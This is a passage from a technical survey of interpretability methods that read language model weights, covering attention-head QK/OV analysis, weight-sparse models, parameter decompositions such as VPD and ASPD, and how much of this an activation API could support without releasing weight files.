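The researchers tested both measures on GPT-2 small, where earlier work had identified heads that together complete sentences such as "Ann and Bob went out, and Ann gave a drink to". They ranked pairs of heads by each measure and checked whether the top pairs contained the known heads. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the new measure averaged 0.395 and the composition score 0.265. Since 36 of the model's 144 heads counted as correct, a random ranking would get roughly 0.25, so the composition score did barely better than chance. The new measure also scored higher in BLOOM-560M (0.268 to 0.141) and Qwen2-0.5B (0.251 to 0.190). All three models have fewer than a billion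 parameters, and the known heads all come from one task.

### What researchers have found this way

Anthropic analysed small transformers with one or two attention layers and no MLPs. In the one-layer models, the tables show patterns such as "keep … in mind", where "keep" appears earlier in the text, "in" is the current token and "mind" is the prediction. In one model, 10 of the 12 heads were copying, according to the eigenvalue test. The tables also revealed a systematic mistake, which is that a head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" more likely. This happens because one table pairs "keep" with the current token and the other pairs it with the prediction, but neither table combines all three tokens.

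In a two-layer model the researchers found induction heads, which look back for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. This takes two heads. One in the first layer copies each token's identity to the next position, and one in the second layer uses that copy in its keys. If this account is right, the matrix

$$W_E\, W_{QK}^{(2)} \big(W_{OV}^{(1)}\big)^\top W_E^\top$$

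should match each token with itself, and the second head's OV circuit should copy. Both had strongly positive eigenvalues for every induction head. The researchers then ran the model on random tokens repeated three times, and the heads still found the right positions.

The method works on full-sized models for some questions. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) computed OV tables for every head in six models, the largest of them Llama 3.1 70B. It tested the heads on lists of token pairs for 20 relations, such as country and capital. A head's score for a relation is the share of pairs $(s, t)$ for which $t$ is among the highest entries in row $s$, usually the top 10, or the top 25 for Llama. Elhelo and Geva counted a head as implementing a relation if it scored at least 15%.

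They then compared the scores with what the heads did on prompts such as "This is a document about England". In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation was between 0.71 and 0.95 for most relations when each head could attend only to the word in question. They also removed up to 150 of the top-scoring heads for a relation in Pythia 12B and measured the model's accuracy on questions that need it:

| Relation | All heads present | Top-scoring heads removed | Random heads removed |
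|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Country to language | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Word to first letter | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.87 |
| Copying | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |

Removing the country-to-capital heads left accuracy on other relations unchanged. But removing the heads that turn adjectives into comparatives cut accuracy on other relations from 0.92 to 0.63, so the model uses those heads for other relations too. The drops were often smaller in the Llama models. Even so, this is the best evidence that a table computed without running the model can identify heads that affect its output. The tables also identified 25 previously unreported heads in GPT-2 small that copy names or map countries to capitals.

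Researchers have since applied the analysis to other kinds of model. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) used eigenvalues to identify a copying head in a model with one layer and two heads. *Induction in Both Directions* applied OV tables to diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens instead of always predicting the next one. McCann used only the norms of the QK and OV circuits in a 104,448-parameter model trained on bracket sequences. One head had a QK norm of 0.37 and an OV norm of 30.16, which suggests that it attends almost evenly and writes a large output, as a head that counts brackets would. Removing it hurt the model's performance more than removing any of the other seven heads.

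### Where the tables mislead

The tables treat token embeddings as a head's input, which is accurate only in the first layer. In later layers, the vector at each position also contains what earlier layers have added. In *Legible-by-Construction*, Oskin (2026) examined a conventional 12-layer model that completed "It was the best of times, it was the" with "worst". The MLP outputs translated into sensible lists of tokens, such as superlatives, but the attention heads' outputs translated into incoherent lists, with "worst" below rank 44,000.

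Elhelo and Geva's larger survey is more encouraging. They gave GPT-4o the most prominent entries of each head's OV table in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B, and it described a pattern for 60% to 96% of heads in the middle and upper layers, but only 20% to 60% in the early and last layers. Early heads are probably harder to describe because later layers use their output, so translating it into next-token predictions misdescribes how the model uses it. Unfamiliar inputs are less likely to be the main difficulty, since early heads should then have been the easiest to describe.

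A researcher can use activations to settle this for a particular head, either by recording the vectors that reach it on real text or by translating its actual output into tokens. When Elhelo and Geva repeated their comparison with words made of several tokens, which no row of the table represents, the correlation held steady or improved in 53 of 64 cases and never fell by more than 0.13.

Another problem is superposition, in which a model represents more features than its residual stream has dimensions by giving them directions that partly overlap. Suppose the example's vocabulary also included "anvil", with the embedding $(0.6, 0, -0.8)$. The OV table would then show that attending to "anvil" raises "Ann" by 1.8. This connection is useless to the model and exists only because the two embeddings overlap. The entry has an effect only to the extent that the head attends to "anvil" on real text.

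Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such entries interference weights and consider them a central obstacle to describing a whole model from its weights. Ignoring small entries doesn't solve the problem because, according to a note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, helpful and harmful connections in a trained transformer occur at every size. The largest entries can be interference, and important ones can be small. The Thread suggests two better measures. A connection's "effectiveness" estimates how much it affects the function the model computes, and its "helpfulness" is the change in the loss when the researcher removes it.

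*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) tested ways of ranking the 128 by 128 connections in Olah and colleagues' toy model. It kept the top-ranked connections and set the rest to zero. With the best ranking, the reduced model had a lower loss than the full one, so some of the interference was harmful. Another way to deal with interference is to split the weights themselves into parts, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that nobody has checked whether this separates real connections from interference in a case where the answer is known.

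Several heads can also perform the same function, so a zero in one head's table may mean only that another head already performs it. In Bushnaq and colleagues' four-layer model, one head in the layer they studied looks like the standard "previous token" head, but several others in that layer also attend to recent tokens. Removing one small part of the query weights that spans the heads reduced attention to recent tokens in all of them. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes a model with two heads whose outputs interfere, so that what they copy from one token depends on tokens elsewhere in the text. Neither head's table shows this dependence by itself. A researcher can detect it by removing heads together as well as singly, or by adding up their outputs on the same text.

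Even a correct table shows only what a head could do. The softmax divides attention among all the tokens in the text, so the effect of one entry depends on the rest. In "Ann, dear", "Ann" gets 79% of the attention. If it were competing with 100 tokens that score zero, it would get 7%, and the head would raise its logit by 0.2 instead of 2.4. Elhelo and Geva's tables leave out the QK circuit, which matters for some relations. For the relation between a word and its last letter, the correlation with the head's real output fell from 0.67 to 0.36 once the head could attend to the whole prompt. Researchers can check what a head does by recording its attention patterns on ordinary text.

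Newer architectures complicate this analysis when they use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same key and value matrices. Elhelo and Geva found that such heads in Llama 3.1 often implement the same relations, and Yamagiwa and colleagues found that the sharing produces many ties in some of their measures.

### Models trained with mostly zero weights

Superposition can make weights hard to read, so one option is to train a model that has less of it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few enough connections for a researcher to trace.

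For each of 20 simple tasks, the team searched for the smallest part of the model that could do it. They removed the remaining nodes by fixing each one's activation at its average over the training data. The resulting circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model with the same training loss. The circuit for closing a string with a matching single or double quote has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first MLP, one neuron detects that a quote has opened and another detects which type it is. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value, which copies the type to the end of the string.

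These sparse models are far less efficient to train and run than ordinary ones, and the team doesn't expect them to reach frontier capabilities. The team also tried using sparse models to help explain an existing dense model, by training them together with maps between the two models' activations, but calls those results preliminary.

Circuits for chosen tasks leave open whether the other weights make sense. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single weights on general text. They set a weight to zero, found the places where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a rule describing those places. Then they restored the weight only where the rule applied, and separately only where it didn't:

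$$\text{score} = \min(\text{recovery},\ 1 - \text{inverse})$$

Recovery is the share of lost performance that returns in the first case, and inverse is the share that returns in the second. A weight passed if its rule scored at least 0.75 and applied to no more than half the text.

| Model | Passed on the text used to write the rule | Passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
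| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

Sparse training helps, but most nonzero weights still failed. Pythia-70m's drop from 12.0% to 0.4% shows how easily a language model produces a plausible rule that doesn't hold up. The study sampled only MLP weights, so it doesn't show whether individual attention weights are interpretable.

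A more basic objection is that the small circuits may not be faithful, meaning that the full model may do the task differently. Fixing the other nodes at their averages tests only one way of removing them. Bushnaq and colleagues set a stricter standard for their own method, under which the important parts must be enough whichever combination of the other parts remains, including combinations chosen to cause failure. Gao and colleagues also ran the reverse test and found that removing only the circuit's nodes badly damaged performance. Their best answer to the objection is a successful prediction about one circuit. They found that the model measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging over the whole text, which implies that it should fail on long lists. The full model did, and so did dense models of similar ability. This supports their account of that circuit, but they studied only three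 circuits by hand and chose those because they looked simple.

### What an activation API could reproduce

With suitable hooks, an API could supply nearly everything in this section without releasing a weight file.

| Output | Access that reproduces it |
|---|---|
| Attention patterns and head outputs on real text | Read access at each head's attention pattern and output |
| OV table | Write access to the head's value input after normalisation, read access to that head's output, and a way to convert vectors to logits |
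| QK table | Write access to the head's query and key inputs after normalisation, and read access to its attention pattern |
| Composition scores | The same hooks as for both tables |
| Eigenvalue ratio | The complete OV circuit, or a job run by the holder |

Read access alone is enough to find the heads that implement a known relation. Elhelo and Geva's comparison on prompts does this using only head outputs and the unembedding.

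The write access that lets researchers reproduce the tables also lets them recover the circuits, using the basis-vector probes described in the previous section. If the API allowed hooks only on whole attention blocks, the heads' OV circuits would be mixed together. But if it also let researchers overwrite attention patterns, they could set every other head's pattern to zero and read the remaining head's OV circuit by itself.

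Composition scores need less data than the tables do. If $z$ and $z'$ are independent random vectors with standard normal entries, the average of $(z M z'^\top)^2$ equals $\lVert M \rVert_F^2$, so about 800 random pairs are enough to estimate a norm with a typical error of 5% or less at any width. A QK matrix of width 768, by comparison, has about 590,000 entries. A strict limit on returned data could allow these estimates and still prevent full recovery of the matrix.

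A simpler arrangement is for whoever holds the weights to compute the summaries and share those. QK and OV analysis still depends on information in the weights, but the researcher doesn't need a copy of them. For GPT-2 small, the summaries are 144 eigenvalue ratios and three composition scores for each of 9,504 pairs of heads, which reveal very little about the weights. Large token tables are harder to share safely, because a complete OV table contains the head's circuit in another form.

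## Splitting the weights into parts that do separate jobs

Attention heads and neurons are convenient parts to study because the architecture defines them, but a job isn't necessarily confined to one head or neuron. Parameter decomposition searches for better parts by writing a model's weights as a sum of simple pieces and training the pieces so that only a few matter on any given input.

The most developed version comes from Bushnaq and colleagues, most of whom work at the interpretability company Goodfire or the research programme MATS. They require four things:

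- Together, the parts add up to the original weights.
- The model needs few of them on any one input.
- Removing the others, wholly or partly and in any combination, leaves the output unchanged.
- Each part is as simple as possible.

The first requirement rules out parts that reproduce the model's outputs but have nothing to do with its weights, and the last prevents the whole model from counting as a single part.

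### Removing parts together or in any combination

Take a layer with two inputs and one output that subtracts the second input from the first. One way to split its weights is

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix} = \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}}_{A} + \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0\\-1\end{pmatrix}}_{B}$$

For the input $(1, 1)$, part $A$ contributes 1 and part $B$ contributes −1.

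| Parts kept | Output for $(1, 1)$ |
|---|---|
| Both | 0 |
| Neither | 0 |
| Only $A$ | 1 |
| Only $B$ | −1 |

Removing either part alone changes the output, but removing both together doesn't. A test that only removes them together would therefore count neither as needed, and the resulting explanation would leave out that the layer compares two numbers here and finds them equal. A test that covers every combination counts both parts as needed.

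The stricter test also favours a better description, which keeps $W$ whole as one part that reads the difference between the inputs. On $(1, 1)$ that difference is zero, so removing any fraction of the part changes nothing. This description therefore needs no parts on that input, while the other needs two.

Bushnaq and colleagues give a more extreme case. For each text in the training data, someone could invent a part that reproduces the model's output on that text and mark it as needed only there. Removing all the other parts together would still give the model's exact output, even though this decomposition is only a lookup table. The decomposition no longer reproduces the output if some of the other texts' parts stay switched on.

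### From APD to SPD to VPD

*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) traces the approach to attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which appeared in 2025. Each APD component is as large as the model itself, so decomposing 28 million weights into 10,000 components would take 280 billion numbers.

Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), from later in 2025, uses rank-one matrices instead, each defined by two vectors. In a model of that size, 10,000 of these matrices take at most about 38 million numbers to store. To test whether the unneeded parts can be removed, SPD multiplies each one by a random number between 0 and 1, called a mask, and checks the output. This made it practical to decompose harder toy models, and other researchers applied SPD to one layer of GPT-2 small.

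Random masks can miss the worst combinations. In the example above, the masked output is $m_A - m_B$ when it should be 0. Its average squared error is 1/6 under random masks and 1 in the worst case. If 100 such pairs feed the same output, the random errors mostly cancel and the average squared error is about 17, but setting every $m_A$ to 1 and every $m_B$ to 0 gives a squared error of 10,000.

Bushnaq and colleagues ran into this problem when they moved to language models. When they trained with random masks alone, they could find masks that made the output worse than random guessing. Their adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), released in May 2026, therefore searches for damaging masks during training. It also adds a penalty that discourages one part from doing several jobs. VPD was the first of these methods to decompose a whole language model.

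In 2025, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey introduced local loss landscape decomposition. Without removing any parts, it looks for directions in weight space such that each input's weight gradient can be reconstructed from only a few of them.

### The VPD procedure

VPD splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents and a remainder. With vectors as rows,

$$W = \sum_{c=1}^{C} v_c^\top u_c + \Delta$$

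Subcomponent $c$ measures how far the input points along $v_c$ and adds that amount of $u_c$ to the output. The method can use more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so it can separate mechanisms that share directions because of superposition. The remainder $\Delta$ is the part of the matrix that the subcomponents don't yet cover, so the subcomponents and $\Delta$ always add up to exactly the original matrix.

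Training repeats these steps:

1. Run the original model on some text, and record its predictions and the input to every matrix.
2. Feed those inputs to a second network, which estimates the causal importance $g$ of each subcomponent at each token. An importance of 1 means the model needs the subcomponent there, and 0 means that removing it should make no difference.
3. Choose a number $r$ between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent and set its mask to $m = g + (1-g)\,r$. The mask therefore lies between the importance and 1. The remainder always has importance 0, so its mask can take any value from 0 to 1.
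4. Multiply every subcomponent and remainder by its mask, and run the model with the resulting matrices. The weights now differ from one token position to the next.
5. Measure how far the predictions have moved, and adjust the subcomponents and the importance network to reduce the difference.

The importance network is much larger than the model it helps to explain. Based on the dimensions in the paper, its eight transformer layers contain about 400 million weights, while the decomposed matrices contain 28 million.

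Five losses guide the training:

| Loss | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the predictions when $r$ is random |
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the predictions when gradient ascent has chosen $r$ to do the most damage |
| Importance minimality | The total importance of all subcomponents |
| Frequency minimality | Subcomponents that are important on many tokens |
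| Remainder size | The squared entries of $\Delta$ |

For a batch of $N$ tokens, the two minimality losses are

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t,c} g_{t,c}^{\,p} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t,c} g_{t,c}^{\,p}\,\log_2\Big(1+\sum_{t'} g_{t',c}^{\,p}\Big)$$

where $p$ is a positive constant that falls during training. The frequency loss is there because a single rank-one matrix can hold two unrelated mechanisms, for example one that operates when the input points along $v_c$ and another when it points the opposite way. A subcomponent that is fully important on 1,000 tokens of a batch costs about 9,970 before division by $N$. Splitting it into two subcomponents that cover 500 tokens each costs about 8,970. The reconstruction losses stop this splitting from going too far, because the model has to keep working when the other pieces are partly on.

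### A four-layer language model in 10,000 parts

Bushnaq and colleagues tested VPD on a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, including embeddings. They trained the model on the Pile, a public text collection, and split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. By the end of training, only 9,972 were still in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each token position.

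The researchers measured the model's loss on new text under different masks to see how much of the model these parts capture. They also reported "pretraining compute recovered", which is how far through its original training the model was when its loss matched the masked model's.

| What the model runs with | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, no remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
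| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each subcomponent multiplied by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The subcomponents cover nearly everything when all of them are on. With only the ones VPD marks as important, the model performs about as well as it did 12% of the way through training. Leaving the others partly on lowers the loss from 2.94 to 2.84, so some of the parts that VPD marks as unneeded help.

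The adversarial results are worse. The researchers used gradient ascent to search for damaging masks for longer and longer, and measured the KL divergence from the original predictions, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

| Search steps | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.83 | 1.35 | 3.84 | 25.3 | 40.2 |

Giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability would score at most 10.8, so after 160 steps the model does worse than it would by guessing uniformly. The third requirement therefore holds only against short searches. Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than this, but they argue that complete robustness would be too strict, because a search could combine tiny amounts of interference from parts that are idle. They suggest testing whether the decomposition still holds under the removals a researcher would actually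 make. Passing this test may be enough for editing a model, but it's weaker than showing that the parts are independent.

Even imperfect adversarial masks can reveal mistakes. Given the text "< u , v", the model predicts a closing angle bracket with probability 0.547. Removing the relevant attention outputs in its second layer cuts that to 0.015. In the extracted circuit, the same removal left the probability at about 1 when all the unneeded parts were turned off together, which would suggest that the layer is irrelevant. Under adversarial masks, the probability fell to 0.021, close to the full model's 0.015.

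It's less clear whether VPD finds the same parts every time. When the researchers gave it between half and four times as many subcomponents, the number in regular use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, which suggests that this number depends on the model rather than on how many subcomponents are available. But Vigouroux and Sharkey report that matching parts from two runs with different random starting points had average cosine similarities of only 0.48 for the write vectors and 0.51 for the read vectors, where 1 means the same direction. Some of this difference is harmless, because if a mechanism needs two rank-one matrices, only their sum matters, and each run can divide it differently.

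### Comparison with transcoders

The main alternative for MLPs is the transcoder, a wide network that learns to reproduce an MLP's output from its input with only a few hidden units active at a time. Transcoders learn from activations, and their weights don't have to resemble the MLP's.

Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLPs with either transcoders or the active VPD subcomponents. For a given number of active units, VPD raised the loss less than transcoders did, under all three ways of counting the units. This comparison favours VPD because it trains on the model's final predictions, while transcoders usually train on each layer's output. When they trained both methods on the same objective, VPD's advantage disappeared, though it still performed better when the test differed from the training objective.

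VPD's parts were about as easy to interpret as ordinary transcoder units, but only after the researchers ignored importances below 0.1. They measured this by asking a language model to find the one text in a group that doesn't activate a given unit. VPD's clearer advantage is that the number of units it uses doesn't grow with the size of the decomposition. Transcoders given more units use nearly all of them, often by splitting a general unit into narrower ones.

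### Attention patterns spread over several heads

VPD can also decompose attention, and its subcomponents can span multiple heads. In the model's second layer, every query and key subcomponent has some weight in several heads.

Splitting the query and key matrices also splits the QK circuit, the product that sets where a head attends. For head $h$ and a distance of $\tau$ tokens,

$$W_Q^h R_\tau (W_K^h)^\top = \sum_{c,c'} v_{Q,c}^\top \left(u_{Q,c}^h\, R_\tau\, (u_{K,c'}^h)^\top\right) v_{K,c'}$$

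where $R_\tau$ is the rotation that encodes position. The bracket is a single number, which gives the strength of the interaction between one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent. The layer uses 15 query and 48 key subcomponents, so 720 such pairs account for nearly all of its attention scores. A researcher can compute the strengths from the weights, and needs data only to find out whether each subcomponent usually has a positive or negative activation.

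One of these subcomponents, in the query weights, makes several heads attend to recent tokens by interacting with one key subcomponent. It also interacts with a second key subcomponent, which responds to punctuation, line breaks and other boundaries. This second interaction has a different range in each head, so some heads attend to nearby boundaries and one attends to boundaries much further back.

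A third, more selective example is a group of subcomponents that together detect phrases such as "it is" and "there seems". One query subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and interacts with two key subcomponents, one for "it" and the other mainly for "there". The interaction happens mostly in one head, with a smaller contribution from another. The detector is crude, because it also connects a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

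These examples support the claim that a head is sometimes the wrong unit to study. They come from one layer of a small model, though, and the researchers haven't traced what later layers do with the information.

### Decomposing only part of what a model does

VPD needs more compute the more a model can do, even if a researcher cares about only one behaviour. Vigouroux and Sharkey's targeted version looks only for the parts that handle chosen texts, and leaves the rest of the weights in a remainder. On the chosen texts, the adversarial masks can switch off the remainder, so the subcomponents must reproduce the model's behaviour without it. On all other text the remainder stays fully on, so it can hold anything irrelevant to the chosen texts.

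They used this to extract the parts of the same four-layer model that process CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. The run used about 7% of the compute of the full decomposition and found 1,638 subcomponents. A model made only of those parts stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a KL divergence of about 0.6, but the divergence was 2 or more on every other language tested.

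The targeted method may miss backup mechanisms. Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a toy model to perform the same copying task in two attention layers, so that either layer could do it alone. The decomposition left many of the duplicate parts in the remainder. Vigouroux and Sharkey also found early signs of this problem in the CSS results. Full VPD's objective also rewards ignoring duplicates, which matters to anyone who wants to delete every copy of a dangerous piece of knowledge.

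### Reaching larger models

In September 2026, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, in *Weights Read and Write Features*, introduced activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), which works on one matrix at a time in models as large as Qwen-3-8B. It keeps the rank-one parts but trains them to reproduce the matrix's own output $y$, not the model's final predictions:

$$\hat y = \sum_c g_c\,(x\cdot v_c)\,u_c, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{internal}} = \text{average of } \lVert y - \hat y\rVert^2$$

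Here $g_c$ is either 0 or 1. An encoder sets it from the residual stream, switching on an average of 32 features per token. A second loss trains the same features to reconstruct the residual stream. Each weight part therefore corresponds to one activation feature, which researchers can use to interpret the part.

Cao and colleagues compared ASPD with VPD and a transcoder, using one matrix from each of three models. The first three columns below give intruder-test scores, where chance is 0.2. The last three show how selectively deleting parts affected one chosen feature, compared with deleting random parts.

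| | Intruder, GPT-2 small | Intruder, Gemma-2-2B | Intruder, Qwen-3-8B | Selectivity, GPT-2 small | Selectivity, Gemma-2-2B | Selectivity, Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

VPD does no better than chance on the two larger models. It may need different settings at that scale, but Cao and colleagues, who ran VPD themselves, tried several variants and none did well. ASPD's lead over the transcoder is less certain. On Qwen-3-8B, the chosen feature accounted for 5.3% of the total change in features after an ASPD deletion and 5.0% after a transcoder deletion.

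ASPD also drops two of the four requirements. Its parts don't have to add up to the original weights, and it doesn't test whether a researcher can remove them in any combination. Cao and colleagues found that adding losses for these requirements generally made the transcoder worse and had mixed effects on VPD. They still think testing combinations may be valuable, but leave it to future work.

They decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small together, into 442,368 parts. They then looked for the parts behind the attention heads that complete sentences about who gave a drink to whom, using a prompt that names Mary once and John twice. In one head that helps the model avoid repeating "John", deleting a single query part and a single key part removed most of the relevant attention. Other parts were less precise, such as one that responds to any token following a name, when the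 task requires the token that followed "John".

Sparse weight decomposition, from August 2026, is simpler. Yan, Huang and colleagues, in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate $W$ by a product $AB$ in which most entries of both matrices are zero. Each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ form a part with few connections. The method chooses the entries to minimise

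$$\mathrm{tr}\left[(W-AB)^\top G\,(W-AB)\right]$$

where $G$ is the average of $x^\top x$ over recorded inputs. This makes errors count more in directions that the model uses often. The zero-data variant replaces $G$ with the identity matrix and needs nothing but $W$.

On one GPT-2 small matrix, the method came close to the original model's loss after a few thousand tokens, while the trained alternatives needed about a million. Yan and colleagues also found that VPD with its original loss never became accurate enough for a fair comparison of circuits, which supports Cao and colleagues' finding that VPD is hard to apply to other models. At equal accuracy, the method's circuits for four tasks needed fewer connections than those from transcoders or a modified VPD. The same was true for one matrix of Qwen3.5-27B.

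At 75% sparsity, the zero-data variant matched the weights more closely than the fit that used activations, with a relative error of 0.366 versus 0.415. But it preserved the model's behaviour less well, as it raised the loss more.

Sparse weight decomposition is narrower in scope than VPD because it doesn't estimate which parts the model needs on each input. Its parts can also interact strongly in an MLP's nonlinear function. The sparsity depends on the residual stream's arbitrary axes, so decomposing a rotated copy of the model would produce different parts.

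### Editing a model through its parts

If a part does only one job, changing it should change only one behaviour. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a subcomponent that responds to the first character of emoticons such as ":)" and replaced its write vector with the direction for the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

They compared this edit with LoRA adapters trained for the same purpose. An adapter trained on only 10 examples had fewer side effects than the edit on nearby text, but more on text in general. An adapter trained on 947 examples had fewer on both. The researchers say they picked a task for which the model had a few dedicated parts. Editing by subcomponent is therefore promising mainly where training examples are scarce or where someone needs to understand the change.

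Vigouroux and Sharkey made a more demanding edit in a 12-layer model. Python programmers usually write "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". The researchers found parts specific to each phrase, swapped their write vectors and rescaled them. The model then completed "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np", while its predictions on most other text hardly changed. The decomposition wasn't trained for this swap, so the swap's success is good evidence that the parts reflect how the model stores these two phrases. When the researchers decomposed the model using only the two phrases, with no ordinary text as a check, removing any of the resulting parts had large side effects.

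Yan and colleagues used one of their sparse parts to make "down" more likely than "left" after "The opposite of up is". The edit had tiny side effects on seven other prompts, but it was also small, raising the odds of "down" against "left" by only about 24%.

### Which steps touch the weights

VPD reads the weights and runs the model at altered weights thousands of times. Even so, each of its operations has a substitute:

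| Operation in VPD | Substitute |
|---|---|
| Record the inputs for the importance network | None needed, because read access is enough |
| Run the model with masked matrices | Replace the output of each linear layer during the run |
| Search for damaging masks and train the subcomponents | Activation gradients at those outputs |
| Penalise the size of the remainder | Feed random vectors to each layer and compare its output with the subcomponents' output |

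The second substitute works because each matrix is linear. Cao and colleagues write VPD's masked matrices as changes to a layer's output. Substituting the definition of the remainder gives

$$y' = m_\Delta\, y + \sum_c (m_c - m_\Delta)(x\cdot v_c)\,u_c$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the layer's input and ordinary output during the altered run. The researcher supplies the masks and subcomponents, so $W$ doesn't appear in the formula. The host's run computes $y$ and everything that follows.

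VPD can therefore work without a copy of the weights, but it needs hooks on every linear layer, which a researcher can use to recover the matrices. Hooks around whole blocks are safer, but the formula doesn't work with them.

Running VPD on the holder's own servers avoids this problem only if the holder limits what it returns. The subcomponents add up to nearly the whole model, as the loss of 2.72 shows, so returning them all amounts to releasing the decomposed weights. The holder could instead return importances on chosen texts and the strengths of selected interactions, and carry out edits on request.

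ASPD needs less access because its losses use only a matrix's inputs, its outputs and the residual stream. A researcher could therefore train it on exported activations, without gradients from the model or altered runs of it. The same activations would also be enough to test deleting parts, since deleting part $c$ subtracts $g_c(x\cdot v_c)\,u_c$ from the reconstructed output, or $(x\cdot v_c)\,u_c$ from the original output. The researcher would need write access only to see how the deletion affects later layers.

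The export would take up about 49 terabytes for the 2 billion tokens Cao and colleagues trained on, assuming three vectors per token, a width of 4,096 and 16-bit precision. Anyone with the export could also calculate the matrix once the recorded inputs covered all 4,096 directions, so ASPD doesn't need the weight file but still needs data that contains the same information.

Transcoders offer a better way to keep the weights private. Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder is a special case of ASPD in which the encoder reads the matrix's own input, the encoder's directions also serve as the read vectors, and the residual-stream loss is dropped. They applied transcoders to single matrices, but a transcoder normally covers a whole MLP, including the nonlinear function. It is then trained on the block's input and output, which makes the matrices much harder to recover. A provider could export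 those activations at far less risk, and the results on Qwen-3-8B suggest that the researcher might not lose much interpretability. Nobody has compared ASPD with whole-block transcoders on that model, and neither method shows that its parts add up to the weights.

In its default form, sparse weight decomposition can also work from a layer's inputs and outputs. Its zero-data variant uses only the weights, which makes it the clearest case of a method that needs them. The holder of the weights could run it without supplying any text, but the resulting factors approximate the weight matrix, so returning them in full would reveal much of it. Yan and colleagues suggest applying this variant at every step of training to see how circuits develop. They haven't tried this, and it would require checkpoints as well as the final weights.

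## Estimating the local learning coefficient by sampling nearby weights

The local learning coefficient (LLC) is a single number that measures how tightly the loss constrains the weights near a trained solution. To estimate it, researchers move the weights slightly in random directions and measure how much the loss rises. This is a gentler test than parameter decomposition, which removes parts of the weights. Researchers have used the LLC mainly to find stages of training in small transformers.

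The LLC comes from singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter settings compute the same function. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapted the theory to individual trained networks and introduced the usual method for estimating the LLC.

### How fast the low-loss region shrinks

Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of weight settings near the trained weights $w^*$ whose loss is less than $\epsilon$ above the loss at $w^*$. As the tolerance $\epsilon$ shrinks, so does the volume, and the LLC is the exponent $\lambda$ in

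$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,(-\log \epsilon)^{m-1}$$

Once $\epsilon$ is small, the constant $c$ and the whole number $m$ affect the volume much less than $\lambda$ does. When $m = 1$, halving the tolerance $\epsilon$ divides the volume by $2^\lambda$, so specifying a point in the region takes $\lambda$ more bits.

Take a model with one weight, which can move a distance $u$ of up to 1 either way:

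| Rise in loss | Width of the region at $\epsilon = 0.01$ | Width at $\epsilon = 0.0001$ | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u^2$ | 0.2 | 0.02 | 1/2 |
| $u^4$ | 0.63 | 0.2 | 1/4 |
| None (unused weight) | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Making the tolerance 100 times smaller makes the region $100^{1/2} = 10$ times narrower in the first row and $100^{1/4} \approx 3.2$ times narrower in the second. If the loss is a sum of such terms, one for each direction, its LLC is the sum of their LLCs.

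A model whose $d$ weights all behave like the first row therefore has an LLC of $d/2$. Classical statistics uses $d/2$ as a measure of complexity, but this fails for neural networks because their weights are partly redundant. For example, a two-layer network with one unit per layer computes $y = abx$. If the right product is 6, then $a = 2$ and $b = 3$ fit perfectly, and so does any other pair with $ab = 6$. The loss rises only when the product changes, so the LLC is 1/2 even though the network has two weights.

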